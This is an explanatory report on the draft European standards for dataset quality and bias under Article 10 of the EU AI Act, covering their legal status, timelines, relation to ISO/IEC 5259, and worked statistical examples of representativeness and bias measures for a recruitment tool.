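# European standards on data quality and bias under Article 10 of the EU AI Act

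## What Article 10 requires and how far the standards have come

Article 10 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, in force since August 2024) sets requirements for the data behind high-risk AI systems. It covers training data, which a model learns from; validation data, which developers use to tune it; and testing data, which provide an independent check of the finished system. The Act places its main requirements on high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment, exam scoring and credit scoring among them. The provider must meet the Article 10 requirements. A provider is whoever develops or commissions such a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

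Article 10 is worded generally. For instance, it requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative" but gives no measure or threshold for representativeness. Two European standards, both unfinished, should supply the technical content. The dataset standard, prEN 18284 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), will contain requirements and guidance for creating and managing datasets, according to *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. It will also define metrics for characteristics such as relevance, completeness and correctness. The bias standard, prEN 18283, defines concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. According to DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026), it covers bias from data and from algorithm design choices.

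CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards organisations that the EU recognises, are responsible for both texts. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The committee's Working Group 3 drafts the texts. The working texts are confidential, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) bears on this practice.

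The standards matter to providers because, once the Commission has cited a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system built in line with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Until then, each provider has to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means for its product and defend its answer before an authority.

### The text of Article 10

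*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, by Working Group 3 convenor James Davenport (2025), reproduces Article 10 as it stood in June 2025. A year later, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the article but did not change the substance of its paragraphs on governance and quality.

Paragraph 1 applies to high-risk systems whose development involves training a model on data. Any training, validation and testing datasets the provider uses must meet the criteria in paragraphs 2, 3 and 4. The amended version also refers to a new Article 4a(1), which replaces the old paragraph 5 on using special categories of personal data, such as health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias.

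Paragraph 2 requires data governance and management practices that suit the system's intended purpose. Those practices must deal in particular with:

- (a) the relevant design choices;
- (b) how the provider collects data and where they originate, including, for personal data, the purpose of the original collection;
- (c) preparation work, such as annotation, labelling, cleaning, updating, enrichment and aggregation;
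- (d) the assumptions behind the data, especially about what they are supposed to measure and represent;
- (e) whether the necessary datasets are available, large enough and suitable;
- (f) an examination for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination;
- (g) measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases identified under (f);
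- (h) gaps or shortcomings in the data that stand in the way of compliance, and ways of addressing them.

These duties concern what a provider does, so a provider with a good dataset can still fail them if it never examined where the data came from. A company that trains CV-sorting software on past hiring records, for example, is assuming that managers hired the best candidates, and point (d) requires it to formulate that assumption. Point (f) also addresses the risk that outputs influence later inputs. If the software's rankings shape this year's hiring, and the company retrains it on those hires next year, early errors become part of the new training data.

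Paragraph 3 requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors in view of the system's intended purpose. The provider must therefore make the data as complete and accurate as possible, but some wrong labels do not by themselves make a dataset unlawful. The datasets must also have appropriate statistical properties, where applicable with regard to the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. A provider may meet these criteria with a single dataset or several in combination, so a second source could make up for a thin sample of, say, older applicants.

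Under paragraph 4, datasets must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will operate, to the extent that its intended purpose requires. Software trained on French CVs may misread Polish school certificates, so a provider that sells it in Poland must address this in the data. Paragraph 6 covers systems developed without training a model, such as those that apply rules written by hand. For these, paragraphs 2 to 4 and Article 4a(1) apply only to the testing datasets.

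### How a standard gains legal force

Publication by CEN and CENELEC does not by itself give a standard any effect under the AI Act. The process begins with a standardisation request, the Commission's formal order to the standards bodies. A working group then writes the draft. JTC 21 submits its drafts of the AI Act standards to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

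In the enquiry, national standards bodies vote and comment on the draft. The draft needs enough members in favour and enough support when the votes are weighted by population. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that stakeholders from any country with a CEN-CENELEC member can also comment, whether or not they belong to their national standards organisation. After the working group has dealt with the comments, the national bodies normally hold a formal vote on the final text before publication.

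Once a standard is finished, the Commission reviews it and, if its assessment is positive, adopts a decision to publish the reference in the Official Journal, according to the account it gave the European Ombudsman, who oversees the conduct of the EU institutions. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, high-risk systems that conform to all or part of the cited standard are then presumed to meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that the standard or those parts cover, as the Commission restated in its 2025 request.

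The limit at the end of that rule matters in practice for Article 10 because the article's requirements are split between two standards. The dataset draft of 25 June 2025, as Davenport outlined it, referred to the bias standard for removing bias from data and annotations. If the Commission cited one standard well before the other, a provider might have the presumption for, say, the bias points (f) and (g) but still have to show for itself that it meets the requirements on completeness and representativeness.

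### What a provider can do in the meantime

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so their absence neither suspends the law nor prevents compliance. A provider can show directly, in the technical documentation that Article 11 requires, how its datasets satisfy each paragraph of Article 10. It may draw on methods from international standards or the European drafts, but neither gives it the presumption of conformity.

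Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements laid down in an implementing act. It may do so if the standards bodies have declined its request, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate, and if no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard, and a provider that chooses another solution must justify it as at least equivalent. The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, but these carry no presumption.

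Certain EU product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, a manufacturer whose product is a high-risk AI system may use that option only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the requirements in the relevant section of the Act, including Article 10, and it has applied them. If neither covers Article 10, the manufacturer cannot use the option, even if it has applied every other available standard.

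### From the 2023 request to the 2026 drafts

The Commission made its first standardisation request, C(2023) 3215 (known to CEN and CENELEC as M/593), in 2023, before Parliament and Council had adopted the Act. The second item in the request's annex, as quoted by the British standards body BSI, called for one or more standards on "governance and quality of data sets used to build AI systems". That title does not mention bias. In 2025 the Commission replaced the request with C(2025) 3871, which ties the work to the articles of the adopted Act and so covers the bias duties in Article 10(2)(f) and (g) as well as the quality criteria for datasets.

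According to DIN's records, the European project on bias started on 21 August 2024 and the one on datasets on 5 September 2024. That left only about a year to finish the standards, which were due by August 2025. In April of that year, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the work would extend into 2026.

A shortage of experts was part of the difficulty. Both drafts had outlines by June 2025, but the group still needed people to fill in some of the hardest parts. Davenport's presentation that month ended with an appeal for experts, above all on dataset governance and the data life cycle, and he marked the bias draft's section on measures of bias with a request for help.

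The technical boards that supervise the standards programme intervened twice in autumn 2025. On 30 September, according to the ETUC newsletter, they postponed registering any new AI project without a direct link to the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a larger package of measures from a joint meeting on 14 to 16 October. The boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the announcement did not name, and then pass them to the working groups for final comments. The aim was to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

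The same package lets CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote and publish a draft if its enquiry has a positive result. JTC 21 starts work on the next version immediately after publication and takes up the comments from the enquiry there. This saves months, but if a national body identifies a real defect during the enquiry, providers may work with the defective text until the revision arrives. CEN and CENELEC called the measure exceptional and temporary.

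JTC 21 presented a new calendar at its plenary in Copenhagen, with strict time limits for resolving comments. In early January 2026, experts reviewed both data drafts in depth at a three-day workshop in Delft. More changes were under way in February, when ETUC said Working Group 3's next target was to submit both texts to the Commission by 15 June 2026, ahead of the enquiry.

### Where the two drafts stand

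The bias standard has since moved out of the working group. DIN now sells an English-language draft, prEN 18283:2026, with an edition date of November 2026. A draft with a year in its designation is normally one that CEN and CENELEC have issued for enquiry, so the enquiry has probably opened and may have closed.

DIN's entry does not give the enquiry dates for the bias standard, and the edition month is a poor guide to them. The enquiry on the quality management standard ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Yet the German edition of that draft, DIN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), appeared only on 20 February and is dated March 2026. With a similar lag, the enquiry on the bias standard would have opened in the summer. The lag may well be shorter, since the earlier edition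 included a German translation and the listed bias draft is in English only. The German record therefore only narrows the opening date to between the summer and November 2026.

Less information is available on the dataset standard. In August 2026, DIN's project page showed no draft and still had a placeholder for the German document number. The Luxembourg standards body's overview, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), listed both data standards as under development in July. That category was broad enough to include the drafts on risk management and cybersecurity, which were both in enquiry from 15 May to 14 July 2026 (Lithuanian Standards Board, 2026; Lithuanian Standards Board, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, 2026).

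The latest firm evidence shows that the dataset standard was still in preparation in the summer of 2026, with no enquiry on record. The evidence on the bias standard is three months newer, so the gap between the two standards may be smaller than it looks. They share a working group and a June target, but that is no reason to assume that the dataset standard has also entered enquiry. Neither standard is likely to be available by the end of 2026, which was the boards' goal.

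### The precedent of EN 18286

One AI Act standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole standardisation process. It sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, the internal organisation and procedures that Article 17 of the Act requires. At the enquiry stage, the draft fell short on both the number of national members in favour and the population-weighted vote, and it drew 1,288 comments, as ETUC reported. It therefore could not skip the formal vote.

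The project editor prepared responses to the comments, and JTC 21 set aside five days in London in March 2026 for the disputed ones. After a further review of the text as a harmonised standard, the national bodies received it for formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. The vote closed on 11 June, according to the stage record in iTeh Standards' *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), and this time the standard passed. By the end of July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had announced the standard's publication as the first in support of the Act.

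The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert records that the reference to the quality management standard did not appear in the Official Journal until 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es. Providers can now rely on a presumption of conformity for their quality management system. The presumption does not cover their datasets, although a quality management system must include procedures for handling data.

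EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to its citation, including a failed vote and a revision. A draft that passes at the first attempt should be faster. Even if the bias standard takes just as long, it could still reach the Official Journal in the second half of 2027.

### The postponed deadline

The Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 10, were originally to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety law. An EU amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both dates. Article 10 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit-scoring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. The recitals list the late arrival of standards, common specifications and guidance, and the slow appointment of national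 authorities, as reasons for the delay.

The new dates are fixed, even if a standard is late. At the pace of EN 18286, a dataset standard that entered enquiry after 18 December 2026 would miss the deadline for recruitment tools, and providers would have no time between its citation and the start of their duties. They need that time because much of Article 10(2) concerns decisions made before and during data collection. A company cannot easily reconstruct the origin of its records or the reasoning behind its labels after training the model.

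If a provider placed a system on the market before the relevant date, the requirements apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. For AI in regulated products, the Commission may also limit the application of individual articles, including Article 10, where product law already protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

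## What makes a dataset good enough: the dataset standard and ISO/IEC 5259

Article 10 requires both data governance and data quality. CEN-CENELEC's *Data governance and quality for AI within the European context* (2024), technical report TR 18115, defines both. Data governance is the exercise of authority over how an organisation defines, produces and uses its data. Data quality is the degree to which data satisfy stated or implied needs under specified conditions of use. Governance therefore consists of what people do, such as approving a source or deciding who may change a label, while quality is a property of the data and depends on their purpose. A company with an approval form for every dataset may still have thousands of wrong labels, and a company with an excellent dataset of unknown origin fails the duties in Article 10(2).

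TR 18115 was the preparatory survey for the European work on data. According to BSI, its proposers linked it to the dataset item in the Commission's 2023 request. It maps existing laws and standards, compares the quality characteristics in several ISO models and describes practice in Italian and Spanish public administration, but sets no requirements. It also draws on a 2022 workshop by the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. The workshop's chapter on medicine listed completeness, correctness and representativeness among the challenges. TR 18115 treats completeness as a basic characteristic of any data, even a single CV, but representativeness as a characteristic of the dataset as a whole.

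### Four characteristics and four ways to fail

DIN lists four characteristics for the dataset standard: representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness. These are the criteria of Article 10(3), with "correctness" in place of "free of errors". The draft's definitions are not public. *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems* (2020) defines data as correct if they are free from errors, complete if no values are missing, and representative if they reflect the statistical population. In ordinary usage, data are relevant if they bear on the task.

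Take a tool that predicts which applicants will do well in warehouse jobs. Its dataset can meet any three of the criteria and fail the fourth:

- Relevance: the records are accurate, have no gaps and cover all kinds of applicants, but the outcome they record is how quickly each person filled in the application form.
- Representativeness: the records are relevant, complete and correct, but all of them come from one city, and the company recruits across the country.
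- Completeness: the sample mirrors the applicants and every entry is right, but a third of the records have no entry for previous experience.
- Correctness: every field has a value and the sample is sound, but one branch swapped the codes for "passed probation" and "dismissed".

Representativeness is the hardest of these to define. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) point out that the word does not specify the target population, which attributes matter or how to measure the match between sample and population. For the warehouse tool, the population could be last year's applicants or next year's, and the sample could match them on age but not on education.

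*The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024), a systematic review, divides representativeness into variety, depth of data and balance between the classes a model has to predict. These can conflict. If only one applicant in twenty gets a job, a sample with equal numbers of successful and unsuccessful applicants doesn't reflect the applicant pool. A standard that requires "representative" data therefore has to specify which of these it means.

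### The dataset standard in outline

The most detailed public account of the draft is still the outline Davenport presented on 27 June 2025, from a working version dated two days earlier. Section 6 covers dataset governance, including planning before collection and the connection to the provider's quality management system. Section 7 contains a methodology for raw data, and section 8 contains a parallel one for annotations, the labels that people or programs add. The separation is useful because either can be flawed without the other. For example, the CVs in a hiring dataset may contain no errors while the label "good hire" reflects one manager's preferences.

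Both sections refer to the bias standard and, for poisoned data (data that an attacker has manipulated), to the cybersecurity standard. Davenport explained that JTC 21 could not easily rely on another committee's existing cybersecurity work because the AI Act applies even where the EU's Cyber Resilience Act does not.

Section 9 covers releasing a dataset and takes its terminology from ISO 12792, a standard on AI transparency. Section 10 covers maintaining the dataset and eventually retiring it. A company with ten years of hiring records, for example, would need a rule for deciding when the oldest ones no longer describe the job.

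Section 11 covers the use of datasets in AI, especially the "semantic independence" of testing data. The slides do not define the term, but it probably means that test records must differ from training records in content as well as in form. If an applicant submitted the same CV in French and in English, for example, a search for identical files would miss the pair. With the French version in the training data and the English one in the test set, the model would be tested on content it was trained on, and its test score would be too high.

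There is little evidence of how the text has changed since then. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a survey from April, reports that the dataset draft makes a normative reference to another standard under Article 10, presumably the bias standard. A normative reference makes the cited content part of the requirements, so a provider would need both documents. iTeh Standards' online catalogue has several texts from Working Group 3 but no sample of the dataset draft. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

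### ISO/IEC 5259 part by part

While the European text remains confidential, the fullest published treatment of the subject is ISO/IEC 5259, a series from the international standards organisations ISO and IEC on data quality for analytics and machine learning. It has six parts:

- Part 1 introduces the terms and concepts and gives examples.
- Part 2 contains a data quality model, measures for its characteristics and guidance on reporting the results.
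- Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality. It follows data through eight stages, from the first idea through specification, planning, acquisition, preprocessing, augmentation and provisioning to decommissioning.
- Part 4 describes a process for ensuring the quality of training and evaluation data, including how organisations label data for supervised learning.
- Part 5 is a governance framework for boards and other governing bodies, which have to direct and oversee the work.
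- Part 6, a technical report, describes ways of visualising data quality.

Part 2 is closest to the metrics promised for the dataset standard. The table of contents of its European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists 23 characteristics. Accuracy and completeness are among the "inherent" ones, which concern the data themselves. Relevance and representativeness are in an additional group, with balance, diversity and timeliness. The model is based on two older standards for data in general, ISO/IEC 25012 and 25024, and this group was added for machine learning. Relevance and representativeness, two of the four criteria in Article 10(3), therefore have only a short history in standardisation.

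ISO sells part 2 for 177 Swiss francs, according to ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), and the formulas are in the paid text. The definitions in the ISO/IEC preview do show how such measures work. Each one combines countable elements through a calculation, the "measurement function". One such element is the empty data item, a field without a value. A simple completeness measure on this pattern is:

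completeness = 1 − (empty data items ÷ all data items)

If 500 records have 20 fields each and 300 of the 10,000 fields are empty, completeness is 97%. Similar ratios are possible for correctness and representativeness, though the official versions may differ in detail:

label correctness = correct labels ÷ labels checked

representation of a group = its share of the dataset ÷ its share of the target population

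A computer can count empty fields on its own, but counting correct labels requires someone who knows the right answers, and the last ratio requires figures from outside the dataset. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) similarly divides the measures of ISO/IEC 5259 and 25024 into those that need only the data, those that need parameters and those that need expert knowledge. The paper presents a software library of 20 measures that learns the parameters from clean reference data. The measures detected deliberately introduced errors, and the scores fell steadily as data quality and model performance declined. The library does not yet cover measures that need information beyond the data, such as a comparison with the population of applicants.

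*18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that ETSI, the third recognised European standards organisation, has also published 18 data quality metrics for AI, and that tests on real datasets found privacy risks and gender bias.

### From international to European standard

In early 2025 JTC 21 put parts 1 to 4 of the series to enquiry for adoption as European standards. The enquiry on part 3 ran from 31 January to 3 April, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and the other three had the same dates. CEN approved part 2 on 18 May "without any modification", and parts 2 and 4 came out as European standards two days later. National bodies in 34 countries had until November to make part 2 a national standard. Part 1 has also become a European standard, and the Serbian standards body published its national edition on 30 April 2026, according to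 ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The public record for part 3 ends with the enquiry, so its current status is uncertain.

None of this creates a presumption of conformity. EVS's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Estonian catalogue entry for part 2, lists "None" under related directives or regulations, as does the entry for part 4. The European foreword to part 2 mentions neither the AI Act nor a standardisation request.

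Part 4 remains voluntary, and following it does not prove compliance with Article 10, although some reports of its adoption suggest a stronger role. In November 2026 China's National Data Administration presented part 4, whose development Chinese experts led, as an important technical reference for AI compliance assessment in more than 30 European countries, according to Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026). The number of countries is right, since every CEN and CENELEC member has to adopt a European standard.

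### Why adoption is not enough

An organisation that uses ISO/IEC 5259 sets its own data quality goals. According to the text of part 3 in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), data quality management is meant to reliably meet "a given set of requirements set by the organization". Part 2 is likewise for organisations that want to achieve "their data quality objectives".

A recruitment company could set a target of 95% correct labels, check them and document the result. It could meet that target even if most of the wrong labels were for older applicants. Article 10(2)(f) requires the company to look for biases that could harm people, whether or not this serves its business.

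Part 3 of ISO/IEC 5259 does have a clause on risk management, and part 2 has a term, "data quality subject", for anyone or anything that data quality affects. A careful company could include fair treatment of applicants among its requirements and use the series to manage it. But the series leaves that choice to the company, while the Act requires it of every provider.

According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the JRC's report on harmonised standards for the AI Act also calls for a small number of requirements that apply across systems and sectors, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. Part 3, by contrast, "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics" and lets each organisation tailor the reference process. *Lost in Vagueness* describes JTC 21's task as complementing international standards and adapting them to the Act, which goes further than adopting part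 2 unmodified.

In *Mapping Data Governance Requirements Between the European Union’s AI Act*, Aiyankovil, Hernandez and Lewis split Article 10 into 22 requirements and compared them with at least 135 in ISO/IEC 5259. They found similarities but no direct matches. None of the 22 concepts in part 1 of ISO/IEC 5259 matched a definition in the Act, and Article 10 relies on 74 terms that the Act leaves undefined. These findings are initial, and differences in wording do not prove that the duties differ in substance. But the findings do show that a table pairing each paragraph of the Act with a clause of the ISO text would not be enough.

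There are still good reasons to reuse the series. The JRC's workshop report, which CEN-CENELEC quote in TR 18115, said that agreements between European and international bodies can make international standards usable in Europe, "also as harmonized standards". Aiyankovil and colleagues add that such standards reflect a technical consensus in industry, and that ISO's management standards fit well with EU product certification. A company that sells both in Europe and elsewhere could use one set of measurements for all its markets. Part 3 is also meant to help the holder and the user of a dataset agree on its quality, which matters to providers that buy their data. It would be sensible for ISO/IEC 5259 to supply terms and measures, and for the European standard to specify what providers must examine for the sake of the people affected.

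### A test set with too few older applicants

Suppose a recruitment tool has a test set of 500 records, all complete and correctly labelled. People over 60 are 12% of applicants but only 4% of the set, so it contains 20 of them instead of 60. Their representation, by the ratio above, is one third. Nearly all random samples of 500 applicants would contain between 45 and 75 people over 60, so the shortfall almost certainly comes from the collection process rather than chance.

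The tool makes 2 errors on the 20 older applicants, a rate of 10%. The true rate could be quite different, and the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples, gives a plausible range:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of records, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 20 records, the interval runs from about 3% to 30%, so the provider cannot tell from the existing test set whether the tool fails one older applicant in thirty or almost one in three. With 60 records and the same observed error rate, the interval runs from about 5% to 20%.

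The overall error rate would hide the problem. If the tool is wrong about 5% of the younger applicants, the error rate for the whole set is 5.2%, compared with 5.6% in a set with the right share of older people.

"Sufficiently representative" could mean only that each group has the same share in the data as among the applicants. The provider would then need 60 older people in its set of 500. That would still leave a wide interval, and an even wider one for a group that makes up 2% of applicants, which would have 10 records.

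The phrase could also mean that the data must support a reliable conclusion about each group. With 150 older applicants, an observed error rate of 10% has a confidence interval of about 6% to 16%. A proportional test set would need 1,250 records to include that many. The provider could instead include 150 older people among the 500 and weight the results to calculate the overall error rate. The set would no longer match the population's proportions, but it would be far more informative about older applicants. Article 10(3) leaves room for this, since "appropriate statistical properties" need not mean proportional shares.

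No public source sets a threshold for when a dataset is good enough. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) found the practical meaning of the Act's data criteria "often unclear", and the METRIC framework requires only an "appropriate" number of records. The dataset standard's published scope includes metrics and methodology but no minimum values.

A single number for all systems would make little sense, because wrongly rejecting an applicant does more harm than recommending the wrong film. The standard could require providers to name the relevant groups, state the highest error rate they would accept for each and collect enough records to check it. A provider that accepted at most 20% for people over 60 could not show compliance with 2 errors in 20 records, because the true error rate could plausibly still be above 20%. With 6 errors in 60 records, it would be right at the limit.

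## What counts as bias and how it is to be managed: the bias standard

A test set with enough older applicants lets a provider measure how often its recruitment tool fails them. Whether the result counts as bias depends on the meaning of the word, and the documents around Article 10 use it in four senses:

- **Statistical bias** is a consistent error in one direction. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), known as TS 12791, defines it as a numerical offset between an estimate and the true value. A tool that predicts every applicant's performance five points too high has this bias, although it treats everyone alike.
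- **Difference in treatment** is the usual sense in international AI standards. Smith's *Operationalising AI bias standards* (2023) defines it as a systematic difference in how a system treats certain objects, people or groups compared with others. A tool that ranks licensed nurses above unlicensed ones is biased in this sense, and should be.
- **Unwanted bias** depends on the aims of the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. This sense appears in the published scope of the bias standard.
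- **The biases in Article 10(2)(f)** are those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Here the effect on people matters, whatever the companies intended.

Unwanted bias and the biases in Article 10(2)(f) only partly overlap. If a tool gives lower scores to CVs in an unusual file format, neither the provider nor the employer wants that, but it may not harm anyone's fundamental rights. A bias that harms fundamental rights but that the companies want is more serious.

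### When the provider wants the bias

Suppose a chain of clothes shops wants young sales staff and a provider builds a recruitment tool for it. Under the specification, applicants are a good match only if they are under 35. Annotators label the training CVs accordingly, and the model learns the rule from the labels. EU law prohibits age discrimination in hiring unless the employer can justify it, and wanting a youthful image is unlikely to be a sufficient justification. The labels therefore contain a bias of the kind described in Article 10(2)(f). The provider has to examine the data for it and, under point (g), take measures against it.

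prEN 18283:2026 probably does not cover this case. According to DIN, its scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The age limit is part of the specification, and both companies want it. ETUC similarly described the February 2026 version as addressing bias that the provider or deployer does not intend.

DIN's wording leaves some room for a wider reading. Saying that the scope "includes" unwanted bias does not exclude other kinds. The sentence also ends with "in the context of the AI Act", so one could argue that a provider cannot validly want a bias that the Act obliges it to prevent. A definition or requirement in the full text may settle this, but on its own the scope reads more naturally as limited to unwanted bias.

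It is also unclear whose wishes count when the provider and the deployer disagree. If the provider sells a neutral tool and the shops that deploy it add the age limit in its settings, the shops want the bias and the provider does not.

A gap in the standard would not make the age limit lawful. The provider could not rely on the presumption of conformity on this point, and Article 10(2)(f) would still apply in full. The draft on risk management, which according to ETUC covers risks to fundamental rights, might also cover the problem. But a provider that followed the bias standard step by step might never examine its own specification. An explicit requirement to check the specification against non-discrimination law would prevent that.

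### The bias standard in outline

Davenport's outline of the 25 June 2025 version is also the best public source for the structure of the bias standard. DIN's entry for prEN 18283:2026 has no table of contents, so it doesn't show whether the structure changed in the 17 months between the two versions. At least one more working draft circulated in March 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC, ETUC proposed additional guidance on mitigating bias during a five-week consultation on that draft.

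In the June 2025 version, section 6 covers how bias appears in AI systems and datasets, and section 7 gives examples. For a recruitment tool, bias could appear in the dataset as too few older applicants, or in the system as lower scores for them.

Section 8 contains the requirements for managing bias and covers how they relate to risk management and the quality management system. Those links matter because someone in the company has to act on the measurements, which means deciding how serious a wrongful rejection is, who may approve a tool with a known disparity, and when to repeat the tests.

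Section 9 is about assessment. It includes a process for assessing bias in datasets (9.2) and measures of bias (9.4).

Sections 10 and 11 specify methods for dealing with bias, and both treat raw data and annotations separately. Section 10 covers reducing the bias itself. A provider could, for instance, collect more CVs from older applicants, or have several people label each CV without seeing the applicant's age. Section 11 covers reducing the impact of bias, which is useful when the provider cannot repair the data. If old hiring records reflect the preferences of managers who have since left, nobody can relabel them reliably. The provider could still give those records less weight in training or have a person review the tool's rejections. The outline consists only of headings, so these methods are examples of what would fit.

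The subsections that Davenport listed under sections 10 and 11 concern data and annotations, but the scope also covers bias from algorithm design choices. Such bias can arise even with flawless data. For example, a model trained to minimise its overall error rate can achieve a low rate while making poor predictions for a small group. Davenport's talk was about Article 10, so he may have left out the parts on algorithms.

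### Three measures of bias

The outline does not name the measures in section 9.4, but three common ones show what that section would have to define. Each compares two groups of applicants, A and B.

The difference in selection rates compares how large a share of each group the tool selects:

(selected in A ÷ all applicants in A) − (selected in B ÷ all applicants in B)

The difference in false positive rates compares how often the tool selects people who are in fact unsuitable:

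(unsuitable and selected in A ÷ all unsuitable in A) − (unsuitable and selected in B ÷ all unsuitable in B)

The difference in precision compares how many of the selected people are in fact suitable:

(suitable and selected in A ÷ all selected in A) − (suitable and selected in B ÷ all selected in B)

Suppose a tool produces the following results for 500 applicants:

| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
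|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 400 | 100 |
| Suitable | 200 | 50 |
| Unsuitable | 200 | 50 |
| Suitable and selected | 150 | 20 |
| Unsuitable and selected | 30 | 10 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 20% |
| Precision | 83% | 67% |

With younger applicants as group A, the difference in selection rates is 15 percentage points, the difference in false positive rates is −5 points and the difference in precision is about 17 points. The tool selects older applicants less often, and its selections among them are less often correct.

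The measures require different information. For selection rates, the provider needs only the tool's decisions and each applicant's group. For precision, it must also know whether the selected applicants proved suitable. The false positive rate is the hardest to establish in recruitment because the provider must also know which rejected applicants were unsuitable, and employers rarely find out how someone they rejected would have performed.

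The choice of measure should also depend on whom an error harms. In fraud detection, a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion. In recruitment, a false positive gives an unsuitable applicant an interview, while the error that harms applicants is rejecting a suitable one. In the table, the tool selects 75% of suitable younger applicants but only 40% of suitable older ones, a gap that none of the three measures shows directly.

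ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), known as TR 24027, has sections on equality of opportunity (equal true positive rates), demographic parity (equal selection rates) and predictive equality (equal false positive rates). Precision has no section of its own, though it may appear under "other metrics". A standard has to do more than list such measures, because improving one can worsen another.

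Measures that depend on suitability are also only as reliable as the labels. In the clothes shop example, every applicant aged 35 or over counts as unsuitable by definition. A tool that reproduces these labels perfectly has a false positive rate of zero in both age groups and appears to make no mistakes. The selection rate reveals the problem because it is zero for the older group.

### Discrimination by postcode

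A tool can disadvantage a protected group even if it has no data on who belongs to it. This is called proxy discrimination, and it happens when the tool uses another feature that correlates with membership of the group.

Take 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom belong to an ethnic minority. Of these, 150 live in the north of the city, as do 80 of the other 800 applicants. Managers seldom hired people from the north in the past, and the tool has learned to select 10% of applicants with a northern postcode and 40% of the rest. The selection rates are:

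minority applicants: (150 × 10% + 50 × 40%) ÷ 200 = 35 ÷ 200 = 17.5%

other applicants: (80 × 10% + 720 × 40%) ÷ 800 = 296 ÷ 800 = 37%

The tool has no information about ethnic origin and selects both groups at the same rate within each area, but minority applicants are less than half as likely to be selected overall.

EU law treats a seemingly neutral criterion as indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. The provider of a hiring system that uses postcodes therefore has to ask how they relate to the job. For a repair technician on call, distance may matter, but travel time would measure it better. Deleting the postcode may not help, because the name of a school can contain much the same information.

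### What the draft could take from TR 24027 and TS 12791

TR 24027 would be most useful for the sections on manifestations and examples. It divides the sources of unwanted bias into three groups: human cognitive biases, biases in data and biases from engineering decisions. Its section on data covers problems with labels, non-representative sampling, missing features and the aggregation of data from different groups. The engineering section includes the choice of features and algorithms. The report defines 23 types of bias, by Smith's count.

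TR 24027 lists "requirements bias" among the human biases. Judging by its name, this bias enters when people write down what a system should do, as with the shops' age limit. If the European draft adopted this category, it would cover the age limit, which its scope seems to leave out.

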